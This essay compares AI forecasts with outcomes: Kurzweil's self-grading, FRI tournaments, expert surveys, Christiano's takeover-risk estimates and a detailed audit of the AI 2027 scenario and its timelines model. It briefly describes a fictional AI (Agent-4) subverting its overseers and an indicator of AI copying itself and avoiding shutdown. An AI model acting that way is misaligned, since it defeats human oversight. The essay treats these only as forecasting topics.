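Ray Kurzweil has made far more predictions for specific dates than most people. In 2010 he graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two categories made up 86 percent. Armstrong then had volunteers grade the 2009 predictions independently, and they judged fewer than half true or weakly true. When he repeated the exercise with 105 predictions for 2019, the volunteers judged about a quarter true or weakly true and more than half plainly false.

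The difference comes largely from how strictly one reads the predictions. If a predicted technology exists in only a few laboratories, a generous judge may count the prediction as correct while a strict one may not. Some misses are clear, such as the prediction that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating to computers. Even the strict count is hard to interpret without a rival's forecasts for the same questions, since getting a quarter of bold predictions right could be good or bad. Kurzweil's best-known date for human-level AI, 2029, is still three years away.

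The choice of predictions can also affect how accurate forecasters appear. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades the loudest public claims about AI. By September, four of the five claims it had settled were wrong, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This is weak evidence about forecasters in general because the sample is small and the claims were chosen for their loudness.

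### How a tournament works

In a forecasting tournament, the organisers write each question in advance, with a deadline and rules for deciding the answer. Everyone gives probabilities for the same events, so nobody can choose afterwards which predictions to count.

Tournaments often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance to an event that happens and a 30 percent chance to one that doesn't. The scores are

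(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

and the average is 0.065. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Honesty pays under this rule. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70 percent chance expects a score of 0.21 from answering 70 percent and 0.25 from exaggerating to 90.

#### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with people of their own kind, then joined teams that mixed superforecasters with experts, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage. Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with FRI, gives the final medians for AI:

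| Disaster caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Leaves fewer than 5,000 people, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Leaves fewer than 5,000 people, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts and superforecasters argued for months, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, but the experts' estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was still eight times the superforecasters'. Sceptics argued that an AI would find it extremely hard to kill people in remote places and would have little reason to try, and that people would defend themselves. Worried participants answered that an AI could improve itself until it found a way, and might need to succeed only once.

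The superforecasters and experts disagreed mostly about what AGI would do, rather than when it would arrive. In a follow-up survey, FRI asked participants to suppose that AGI exists by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent, so the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

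Brier scores could never settle whether 0.38 percent or 3 percent is the better forecast of the chance of human extinction by 2100. Nobody would be left to calculate them if humanity died out, and if it survives, the forecasts will score 0.00001 and 0.0009 respectively. That gap is about as large as the gap in score between giving a coin toss a 50 percent chance of heads and giving it a 50.1 percent chance.

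For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. The best scorers in both groups gave lower estimates of extinction. However, the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another. They are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so they may already know one another's opinions. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that the tournament's long-range answers "read more like opinion polls". I think this is fair for the extinction questions, because the answers are scored only against other people's opinions.

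### What the questions have shown so far

The tournament also had short-range questions about AI, which FRI scored in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Both groups had expected much slower progress. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level that July, which gives the two forecasts Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84 (lower is better). A forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts gave them 24.6 percent.

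Later forecasters made the same mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares recent predictions, including his own for FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with what happened. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most of the panel expected, but the score had reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

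AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that this summer leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance of AI solving a Millennium problem this year. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to one. Mathematicians have not yet fully validated it, but few forecasters expected even a credible claim so soon.

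Todd finds that superforecasters and the public made the least accurate forecasts, that AI experts did better, and that leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders promise in six months takes six to 18 months. But Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

### Current forecasts

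Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90 percent chance by 2075. AI Impacts has since run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading conferences. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median date for a 50 percent chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest, from December 2024. The predicted wait has therefore fallen from 45 years to 18, which is within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found to be common among predictions.

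AI Impacts published the latest survey in September 2026. It invited people at nearly 20,000 addresses, about 10 percent responded, and it analysed 1,580 answers. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

The public has expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than experts have. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports a survey in which the American public gave even odds of it by 2026, and another study in which the median expert said 2061. The public's date will have been closer if such machines arrive before about 2043.

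FRI asked its LEAP panel about AGI in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI will exist before 2100 and, if it does, even odds that it will arrive by 2050. For superforecasters, the even-odds year was 2047. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that in 2020, users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected AGI in about 50 years, but by early 2026 they gave it even odds of arriving by 2033. In late July, the site's forecast was October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one.

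Paul Christiano's forecast is much earlier. He helped to invent a training method behind ChatGPT, and gave three public lectures in November 2026. In the first, he said there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He put the chance of takeover at "something like a coin flip" if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can, and hoped that precautions would make it much lower. He added that any figure is a subjective opinion, because no model or reference class supplies one. In his second lecture, he said there was no evidence that progress would slow within four years (BetaKit, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*).

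Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes a more exact forecast of about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. Christiano put the risk of losing control in that year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He said his most obvious past mistake was expecting slower progress.

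### How much of the spread comes from definitions

People who give different dates for "AGI" are often predicting different things. In *My AI Opinions*, for example, Alexander defines it as AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and gives even odds that it arrives by 2034. He separately gives an even chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after that. Someone who defines AGI by its effects on employment could agree with both forecasts and still give a date in the 2040s.

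| Forecast | Milestone | Date for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes a conversation test, two written tests and a video game | 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | 2032 |
| *My AI Opinions* | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
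| LEAP experts | AI beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |

The best way to isolate the effect of a definition is to compare answers from the same population. Metaculus users' forecasts for their two milestones are only four years apart, although one milestone requires a robot. In the AI Impacts survey the gap is 56 years, even though the two milestones mean nearly the same thing. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. One possible reason is that the researchers asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have reminded them of difficulties that "every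 task" did not bring to mind.

Different groups of people also give dates decades apart for similar milestones. The LEAP experts' milestone leaves out physical work, so it should be easier to reach than AI doing every task, but their date is later than the AI Impacts date. *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that the AI Futures Project now gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, a milestone close to LEAP's. Differences in definition therefore explain several years of the spread, and sometimes a decade when one person means what AI can do and another means how it is used. The wording of the question and the choice of people explain much more.

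Even experts on the same panel disagree widely about precise questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 LEAP question about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent, and another quarter put it at 30 percent.

### Tying distant questions to near ones

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to use it, but forecasters can state what they would conclude from events they will soon observe. They do this by answering conditional questions, in which they estimate the probability of one event given another. For example, they can estimate the chance that an independent evaluator will find before 2030 that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They then estimate the chance of catastrophe by 2100 if this happens and if it doesn't.

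Suppose a worried forecaster gives the early event a 40 percent chance, and puts catastrophe at 40 percent if it happens and 15 percent if it doesn't. Their overall estimate is

0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.25

A sceptic gives the early event a 20 percent chance, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 3 percent if it happens and 0.5 percent if it doesn't. The sceptic's overall estimate is therefore 1 percent, which is 24 percentage points below the worried forecaster's. If the event happens, the gap grows to 37 points, because the worried forecaster's estimate rises more. If it doesn't, the gap shrinks to 14.5 points. A good early indicator may change both forecasters' estimates without reducing their disagreement.

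*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 FRI project in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks looking for indicators that would change their minds. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. The best indicator was whether AI would be found able to copy itself, but participants expected the answer to close only a small part of the gap.

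The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly bad outcomes within the next thousand years was 30 percent, and the worried group's was 40 percent. The sceptics apparently expected such changes to come slowly. A singularity is a claim about speed, so this exercise suggests that the possibility of a singularity is close to the centre of the groups' disagreement.

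Conditional forecasts can also mislead people who use them to choose a policy. In a hypothetical example, AI development is equally likely to be in a dangerous state or a calm one. In the dangerous state, governments pause development 80 percent of the time, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 60 to 40 percent. In the calm state, they pause 10 percent of the time, which lowers the chance from 4 to 2 percent. A pause helps in both states, but the overall chance of catastrophe is 36 percent given a pause and only 14 percent without one, because governments mostly pause in the dangerous state.

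*The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes research on whether AI forecasters can avoid this confusion. The best of them now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but about a year ago, when FRI tested such systems on conditional questions, they did significantly worse. FRI now uses the strategy game Freeciv to study cause and effect because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and observe what follows, which they cannot do with AI policy.

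### Whether short-range skill carries over

Superforecasters usually start from the outside view, then adjust a little for the specific case. Alexander suggests that this habit may do worse in AI than trusting one big idea, such as that AI systems improve regularly as companies train them with more computing power. If so, a person's record on elections and wars is weak evidence about their AI forecasts, and Tetlock's foxes may have no advantage in forecasting AI.

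These failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because someone who underestimates progress in general will be wrong about the Olympiad, FrontierMath and programming tests together. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave the four benchmark results about 2.5 times as much probability, on average, as the superforecasters did. The combined likelihood ratio in the experts' favour would be 2.5⁴, or about 40, if the questions were independent and each had that ratio, but only about 2.5 if all four results had the same underlying cause. The true ratio is probably nearer 2.5, and Alexander reports that some experts therefore expect forecasters to do better in future.

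A forecaster who correctly predicted the mathematics results may still be wrong about the questions that matter most for a singularity, such as whether r is above 1 or what superhuman systems would do. FRI found no clear relationship between accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions and beliefs about long-range risk, so the early results do not favour either side on extinction.

*How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a 2026 study in which Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Only people from the AI industry expected economic growth of more than 4 percent a year, even if AI progress is rapid. That rate would be fast for a rich country but far from explosive. These forecasters were right to expect little economic effect so far, but all the evidence comes from before AI can do most work, so it can't show whether they will still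 be right afterwards.

Christiano's one in three chance of superintelligence within a year is unusual because it can be checked soon. Suppose someone starts out trusting Christiano and a sceptic equally, and the sceptic puts the chance at 5 percent. If development has not slowed and superintelligence has not arrived by November 2027, that person should then put about 41 percent of their trust in Christiano, since he also thought this outcome was more likely. If superintelligence has arrived, his share should rise to 87 percent. If companies or governments deliberately slow development before then, as he wants them to, nobody will be able to score the forecast.

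## AI 2027 as a scenario checked against events

Nobody can score Christiano's forecast until November 2027, but the first twenty months of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a much more detailed prediction, can already be checked against events. Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within about a year.

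Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI until 2024. He owed much of his reputation to *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post he wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. His co-author Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the post got most of the next few years right. Its mistakes included predicting that American limits on chip exports to China would come in 2024, when they came in 2022, and expecting a rise in AI-written propaganda that never arrived. Kokotajlo and Alexander wrote *AI 2027* with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland, a superforecaster who ranked first in the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

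They extended trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores to the end of 2026. For the period after that they relied more on war games, expert feedback and their own judgement. The story follows a fictional company called OpenBrain:

- In early 2026 its model Agent-1 speeds up algorithmic progress by 50 percent.
- In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace, and in February Chinese spies steal it.
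- In March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that does the company's programming far faster and more cheaply than its engineers.
- Later in 2027 Agent-4 takes over the research itself, starts to subvert the people overseeing it, and shapes its successor, Agent-5.
- By early 2028 there is superintelligence, and humanity's survival depends on what governments and the company do.

Manuel, who reposted the first half on the Effective Altruism Forum with Kokotajlo's permission, called it the best-researched scenario of its kind.

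### Neither a median nor a confident prediction

When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion was already 2028. He and his co-authors kept the story in 2027 because he still thought that year the most likely, and because rewriting it would have been tedious. The others had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th percentile fast scenario, which means a one in five chance that events move at least that quickly.

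The modal year of a forecast, meaning the single most likely year, can still be unlikely. Suppose someone gives an event a 10 percent chance of happening before 2027, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 12 percent in 2029, and 43 percent after 2029 or never, with only a small chance in any one later year. The mode is 2027 and the median falls in 2029, but there is an 80 percent chance that the event does not happen in 2027.

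In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says he and his colleagues tried to choose the most likely outcome for the most important points, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement. They then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely, for example the exact goals an AI would develop. They also called the pace of their 2027 chapters roughly their median guess, but said it could be five times slower or faster. The scenario allots a year to the step from human-level research engineering to superintelligence, so that step could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

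### The model behind the dates

Along with the story, the AI Futures Project published a computer model that used two methods to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. One extended METR's 80 percent time horizon, starting from 15 minutes, until it reached the length a superhuman coder would need. Lifland put that length at ten years of work, and his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic put it at six weeks. The other method estimated when AI would master RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, and added time for the gaps between a benchmark and real work. The model ran each method many times with different settings, and both methods assumed that AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived.

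In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs under the name titotal published a long critique of the model. His main target was the curve for the time horizon. The forecasters gave roughly 40 percent of the probability to exponential growth and about the same to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

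T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

months. However large n becomes, the total stays below 10T. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time, a finite-time singularity whose date depends only on T. The starting horizon has almost no influence on the result.

The table illustrates this with a first doubling time of 4.5 months and Lifland's requirement of ten working years. It leaves out any help from AI.

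| Horizon at the start | Time needed with constant doublings | Time needed on the superexponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 seconds | 100 months | 41 months |
| 15 milliseconds | 145 months | 43 months |

On AI 2027's superexponential curve, an AI that could only complete tasks lasting 15 milliseconds, too short to be useful, would become a superhuman coder less than seven months after an AI that starts with 15-minute tasks. Choosing this curve therefore largely determines the predicted date, before the forecaster considers what AI can do.

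Past data don't help much with the choice of curve. titotal drew two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, and both fitted METR's results closely. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Epoch AI later ran into the same difficulty. titotal also objected that the forecasters had tested very little of the model against real data, and that the model treated the 15 minutes as exact even though METR's estimate had wide error bars.

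The justification for the curve was conceptual. If AI systems will one day outperform people on tasks of every length, their time horizon must eventually become infinite, so the doublings must speed up at some point. Lifland and Kokotajlo added that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one day to ten. This is a reasonable argument that the trend will bend upwards, but it gives no reason to expect the bend to have started in 2025, or each doubling to take 10 percent less time rather than 2 percent. An infinite horizon is also less dramatic than it sounds, as Ord's example of an AI that stops making mistakes shows.

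### The reply and the rebuilt model

Lifland and Kokotajlo answered within days and paid titotal $500 for finding errors. They admitted that their choice of superexponential curve was fairly arbitrary and dropped one of their arguments for it. They also admitted that a graph they had publicised did not represent a typical run of their model. But they still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. Their updated model had medians of 2029 and 2030 and gave a 25 to 40 percent chance of one by the end of 2027. They said that someone who rejected the superexponential curve altogether but accepted the rest should still put the chance at more than 10 percent.

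The AI 2027 team also defended using judgement where data are missing. For RE-Bench, titotal had criticised them for not simply following a fitted S-curve. They replied that the curve levelled off at a score of 0.5, although people had already written solutions that score 1.0. This is a good answer to that criticism. Their argument that they had the least bad model available is weaker, because the least bad model of a poorly understood process can still be a bad guide to dates.

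In December 2025 they replaced it. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has three stages:

1. AI automates coding. The stage ends with an Automated Coder (AC), which can replace a company's whole coding staff.
2. AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose good research directions and learn from experiments. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which makes human researchers obsolete.
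3. AI improves itself, and the model follows it to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then to superintelligence.

Progress toward superintelligence depends on computing power, human researchers and the AI workforce, and growth in the first two can slow. In some runs of the model, superintelligence follows the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) within months, while in others the intelligence explosion stalls until more chips arrive.

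The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one did. Most of the change came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding. The AI Futures Project said these improvements to the model had changed its views more than any new evidence about AI had.

The new model kept the superexponential trend as its default. Changing only that setting, so that the horizon grew exponentially with computing power and better algorithms, delayed the forecast for an Automated Coder to 2042. The critique by titotal had led to a more careful model, but the assumption he objected to most could still shift the forecast by about a decade.

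### Grading the predictions for 2025

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the scenario with events. It rates the pace of progress on each quantitative prediction relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half speed. The overall figure was about 0.65.

That average conceals large differences:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the scenario expected the best score to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
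- OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- The leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June.
- METR's 80 percent time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the faulty graph that the authors had publicised.

The overall figure also depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the graders averaged within categories first, which gave 58 to 66 percent. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The graders prefer the lower figures because they care more about what AI can do than about how many chips companies own, which is a sensible reason. They were grading their own work, so it is reassuring that they preferred the method that made their scenario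 look worse, given that Kurzweil graded his own predictions much more generously than volunteers did.

The speed-up that AI gives to software research got by far the lowest score, 17 percent. In a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the authors explained that the low score mostly reflected a correction to the starting estimate. When they wrote the scenario, they did not know that METR's trial would find developers working more slowly with AI. The AI Futures Project told another reader that its estimate of the speed-up for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. A year of real improvement therefore counted as almost no progress against the scenario.

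In AI 2027, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence fills 2027, which begins about 21 months after publication and ends after 33. If progress continues at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, those figures become 32 and 51 months, which puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. The AI Futures Project then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. Stretching the timeline this way assumes that the scenario has the right events in the right order and is wrong only about their speed.

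#### What held and what failed

Most of AI 2027's qualitative predictions for 2025 came true. AI agents that could book a trip or order food appeared on schedule and struggled to find users, as the scenario predicted. Coding agents became important well before these agents did. OpenAI and Anthropic both raised their official assessments of the danger that their models could help someone make biological weapons. The authors admit that some of the other correct predictions were easy, since part of what the scenario described was already true in April 2025.

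AI 2027 was most clearly wrong about competition in 2025. It gave its leading company an advantage of three to nine months, but the authors put the real gap between the top American companies at no more than two. This matters to the plot because a company with rivals a few weeks behind has much less room to slow down when its safety team objects. The scenario also predicted that AI would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, but in July 2025 xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The prediction excluded incidents provoked by users, and users had partly provoked this one, so the authors left open whether it counted.

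The chapters for 2026 have a more mixed record. In August the AI Futures Project judged the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate. In the next chapter, "China Wakes Up", China starts to nationalise its AI research and merge its companies' work, but the project saw no sign of either. The scenario puts Chinese models six months behind American ones, which the project thought roughly right, as the measured gap was four months. The project doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached OpenBrain's level of security in the scenario, because they could not yet secure themselves against their own AI agents. The biggest error was in how much attention the public would pay to AI, though the project suspected that it had chosen a poor measure.

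In August they also raised their estimate of the pace to between 70 and 90 percent, using 75 as their working figure. Some of this increase reflects real events, such as rapidly growing revenue. But they stopped counting the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, where the result was poor, so the 65 and 75 percent figures do not measure quite the same thing.

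By the end of 2026 the indicators diverge even more. The scenario had the leading company reaching $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026, which was at least close, since OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in July. A central run of the original model put the 80 percent time horizon at about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by now, but Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in the spring. Getting from four hours to 120 takes almost five doublings, so even if the horizon doubled every 89 days, it would not get there until about June 2027. Horizons on real work inside the companies are much shorter.

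METR's November assessment of Anthropic suggests the opposite. The AI Futures Project calculates that, if the assessment is right, AI's acceleration of progress is five months ahead of the scenario. However, METR measured the pace of overall progress, while the scenario's multipliers cover only algorithms, which it treats as about half of progress. METR's figures imply that AI made overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. If all of that speed-up came through better algorithms, algorithms were improving about 2.2 times as fast, somewhat above the scenario's figure of 1.9 for the end of 2026. But METR would not have been surprised by a much smaller speed-up, and at the low end of METR's range, the scenario would still be ahead of reality.

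### How the authors' dates moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the two main forecasters' median forecasts with dates and sources. The figures below are for AGI, which they now define as TED-AI.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 (Kokotajlo, early in the year), 2021 (Lifland) | 2050 | 2060 |
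| Start of 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| August 2025 (Kokotajlo), July 2025 (Lifland) | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland reversed direction and moved their TED-AI medians about a year and a half earlier, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). For the Automated Coder, Kokotajlo went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their reasons included METR's faster trend, the strong results of Claude Opus 4.6 and the popularity of coding agents. In August they moved their dates slightly earlier again.

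After METR's report in November, everyone who wrote the new update expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development substantially. Zvi reports that their 35 to 65 percent chance of automating all white-collar work before 2028 refers to the later TED-AI milestone, so some of them think that milestone will probably come in 2028 or later.

### Comparing the same milestone

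These forecasts are easy to misreport because an AC, a SAR and a TED-AI could arrive years apart. An AC still needs people to decide which experiments to run, and a SAR might be far better at AI research than at law or medicine. Comparing Kokotajlo's AC median of mid-2028 with his earlier AGI median of December 2030 would wrongly suggest a change of two and a half years, when he had moved each date by only about a year and a half.

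一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, an article on a Japanese technology site, reports that the predicted arrival of AGI and superintelligence had slipped by about four years, from 2027 to May 2031 and July 2034. But 2027 was the year in which the scenario was set, and the 2031 date was for an Automated Coder rather than AGI. Both later dates came from the new model with Lifland's settings, which its website displayed by default. Kokotajlo's AGI median had moved by two to three years. The AI Futures Project found similar mistakes in the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other newspapers, though it accepts some of the blame for not publishing its old medians more prominently.

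Even within one model, a median date can mean two things. The website showed the result when every input takes its median value, which is not the median of all the possible results. Suppose a project has two stages, and each is equally likely to take one, two or nine years. The median for each stage is two years, and those medians add up to four. But at least one stage will more likely than not take nine years, so the median for the whole project is ten.

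The assumptions behind the forecasts have also changed. Since August, the forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without government action or voluntary pauses to slow it. Earlier forecasts did not assume this consistently, so the change may explain part of any difference between a January date and a November one.

### Updating on evidence or absorbing it

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the longer timelines of November 2025 as proof that the scenario had never rested on sound analysis. He had called it a work of fiction and said the future would almost certainly not unfold as described. The second claim is true of any scenario that detailed, so it does not distinguish good scenarios from bad ones. He also concluded that AGI would not arrive before Trump's second term ends in January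 2029. Kokotajlo's median of about 2030 did not support this, since it left a substantial chance of AGI before 2029.

A better criticism is that the authors can fit their model to whatever happens. They moved their dates later when progress looked slow and earlier when it looked fast, always with a reasonable explanation. In April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that cut alone makes his date about six months earlier, which is more than a third of his total change. Data from inside OpenAI later suggested that benchmark horizons overstate what agents can do in real research, which is a reason to raise the requirement rather than lower it.

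In August the authors added two new ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. In a simplified version of the second method, the gain from AI (the speed-up minus 1) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and gives a date of about May 2028. With a present speed-up of 1.04, which he regarded as roughly the lowest possible, the same calculation gives spring 2030. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and took this as a reason for a little more confidence. But he had chosen the inputs for all of them, and the authors admit that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

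Another warning sign in Lifland's record is that his median fell five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031. Carlsmith argues that a rational forecaster should not expect to keep revising in the same direction, so Lifland was probably revising too little each time. Lifland attributes one of the falls at least partly to spending time with people who expected AI sooner, which suggests social influence more than evidence.

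The authors do respond to evidence. They published a dated list of their changes of mind, paid a critic, and announced in February which measurements they would watch, which people who only want to protect a belief rarely do. The largest changes to their forecasts also have identifiable causes. Lifland moved his median back two years in July 2025 after the corrections to the model and METR's trial, and he moved his date for a SAR forward by about three years in November after METR's report. But the model constrains their forecasts much less than its equations suggest, because so many of its inputs are guesses. Their probabilities are best treated as the opinions of well-informed people and tested by scoring them against what happens.

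### Observations that would count against them in 2027

AI 2027 predicts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. That prediction will be wrong if people at the leading companies are still choosing most of the important experiments at the end of the year and nobody has deliberately slowed development. If AI 2027 gives the prediction a 60 percent chance and a sceptic gives it 10 percent, then by the calculation used for Christiano's forecast, an undecided observer's trust in AI 2027 should fall from 50 to 31 percent if no such AI arrives and rise to 86 percent if one does. Zvi is less confident about 2027 but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, so it would take longer for events to contradict him.

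Several results before then would help test the forecast. The authors' model requires an Automated Coder first, so it would count against their forecast if a company still needed its software engineers next summer. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 35 percent of research tasks that take a person four to eight hours. If that share is still below half in mid-2027, it is hard to see how AI could replace every researcher by December. The same is true if Anthropic's models keep improving at about twice the old rate without accelerating further.

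Measuring AI's research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, would test AI 2027's reasoning as well as its dates. A company could have its best AI and its experienced researchers each choose 50 experiments, run them all with the same computing power, and have reviewers judge the results without knowing who chose which. If the AI's experiments were just as useful and the company's progress still did not accelerate, AI 2027 would be wrong about the main cause of the intelligence explosion it predicts.

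A deliberate slowdown could excuse almost any missed date in AI 2027, and companies have already paused some of their training this year. Since August, the authors' model has simulated training runs, and they can use it to estimate how much a cut in computing power delays each milestone. If they published the estimated delay when a pause began, observers could add it to the original date and check the forecast against the adjusted date.
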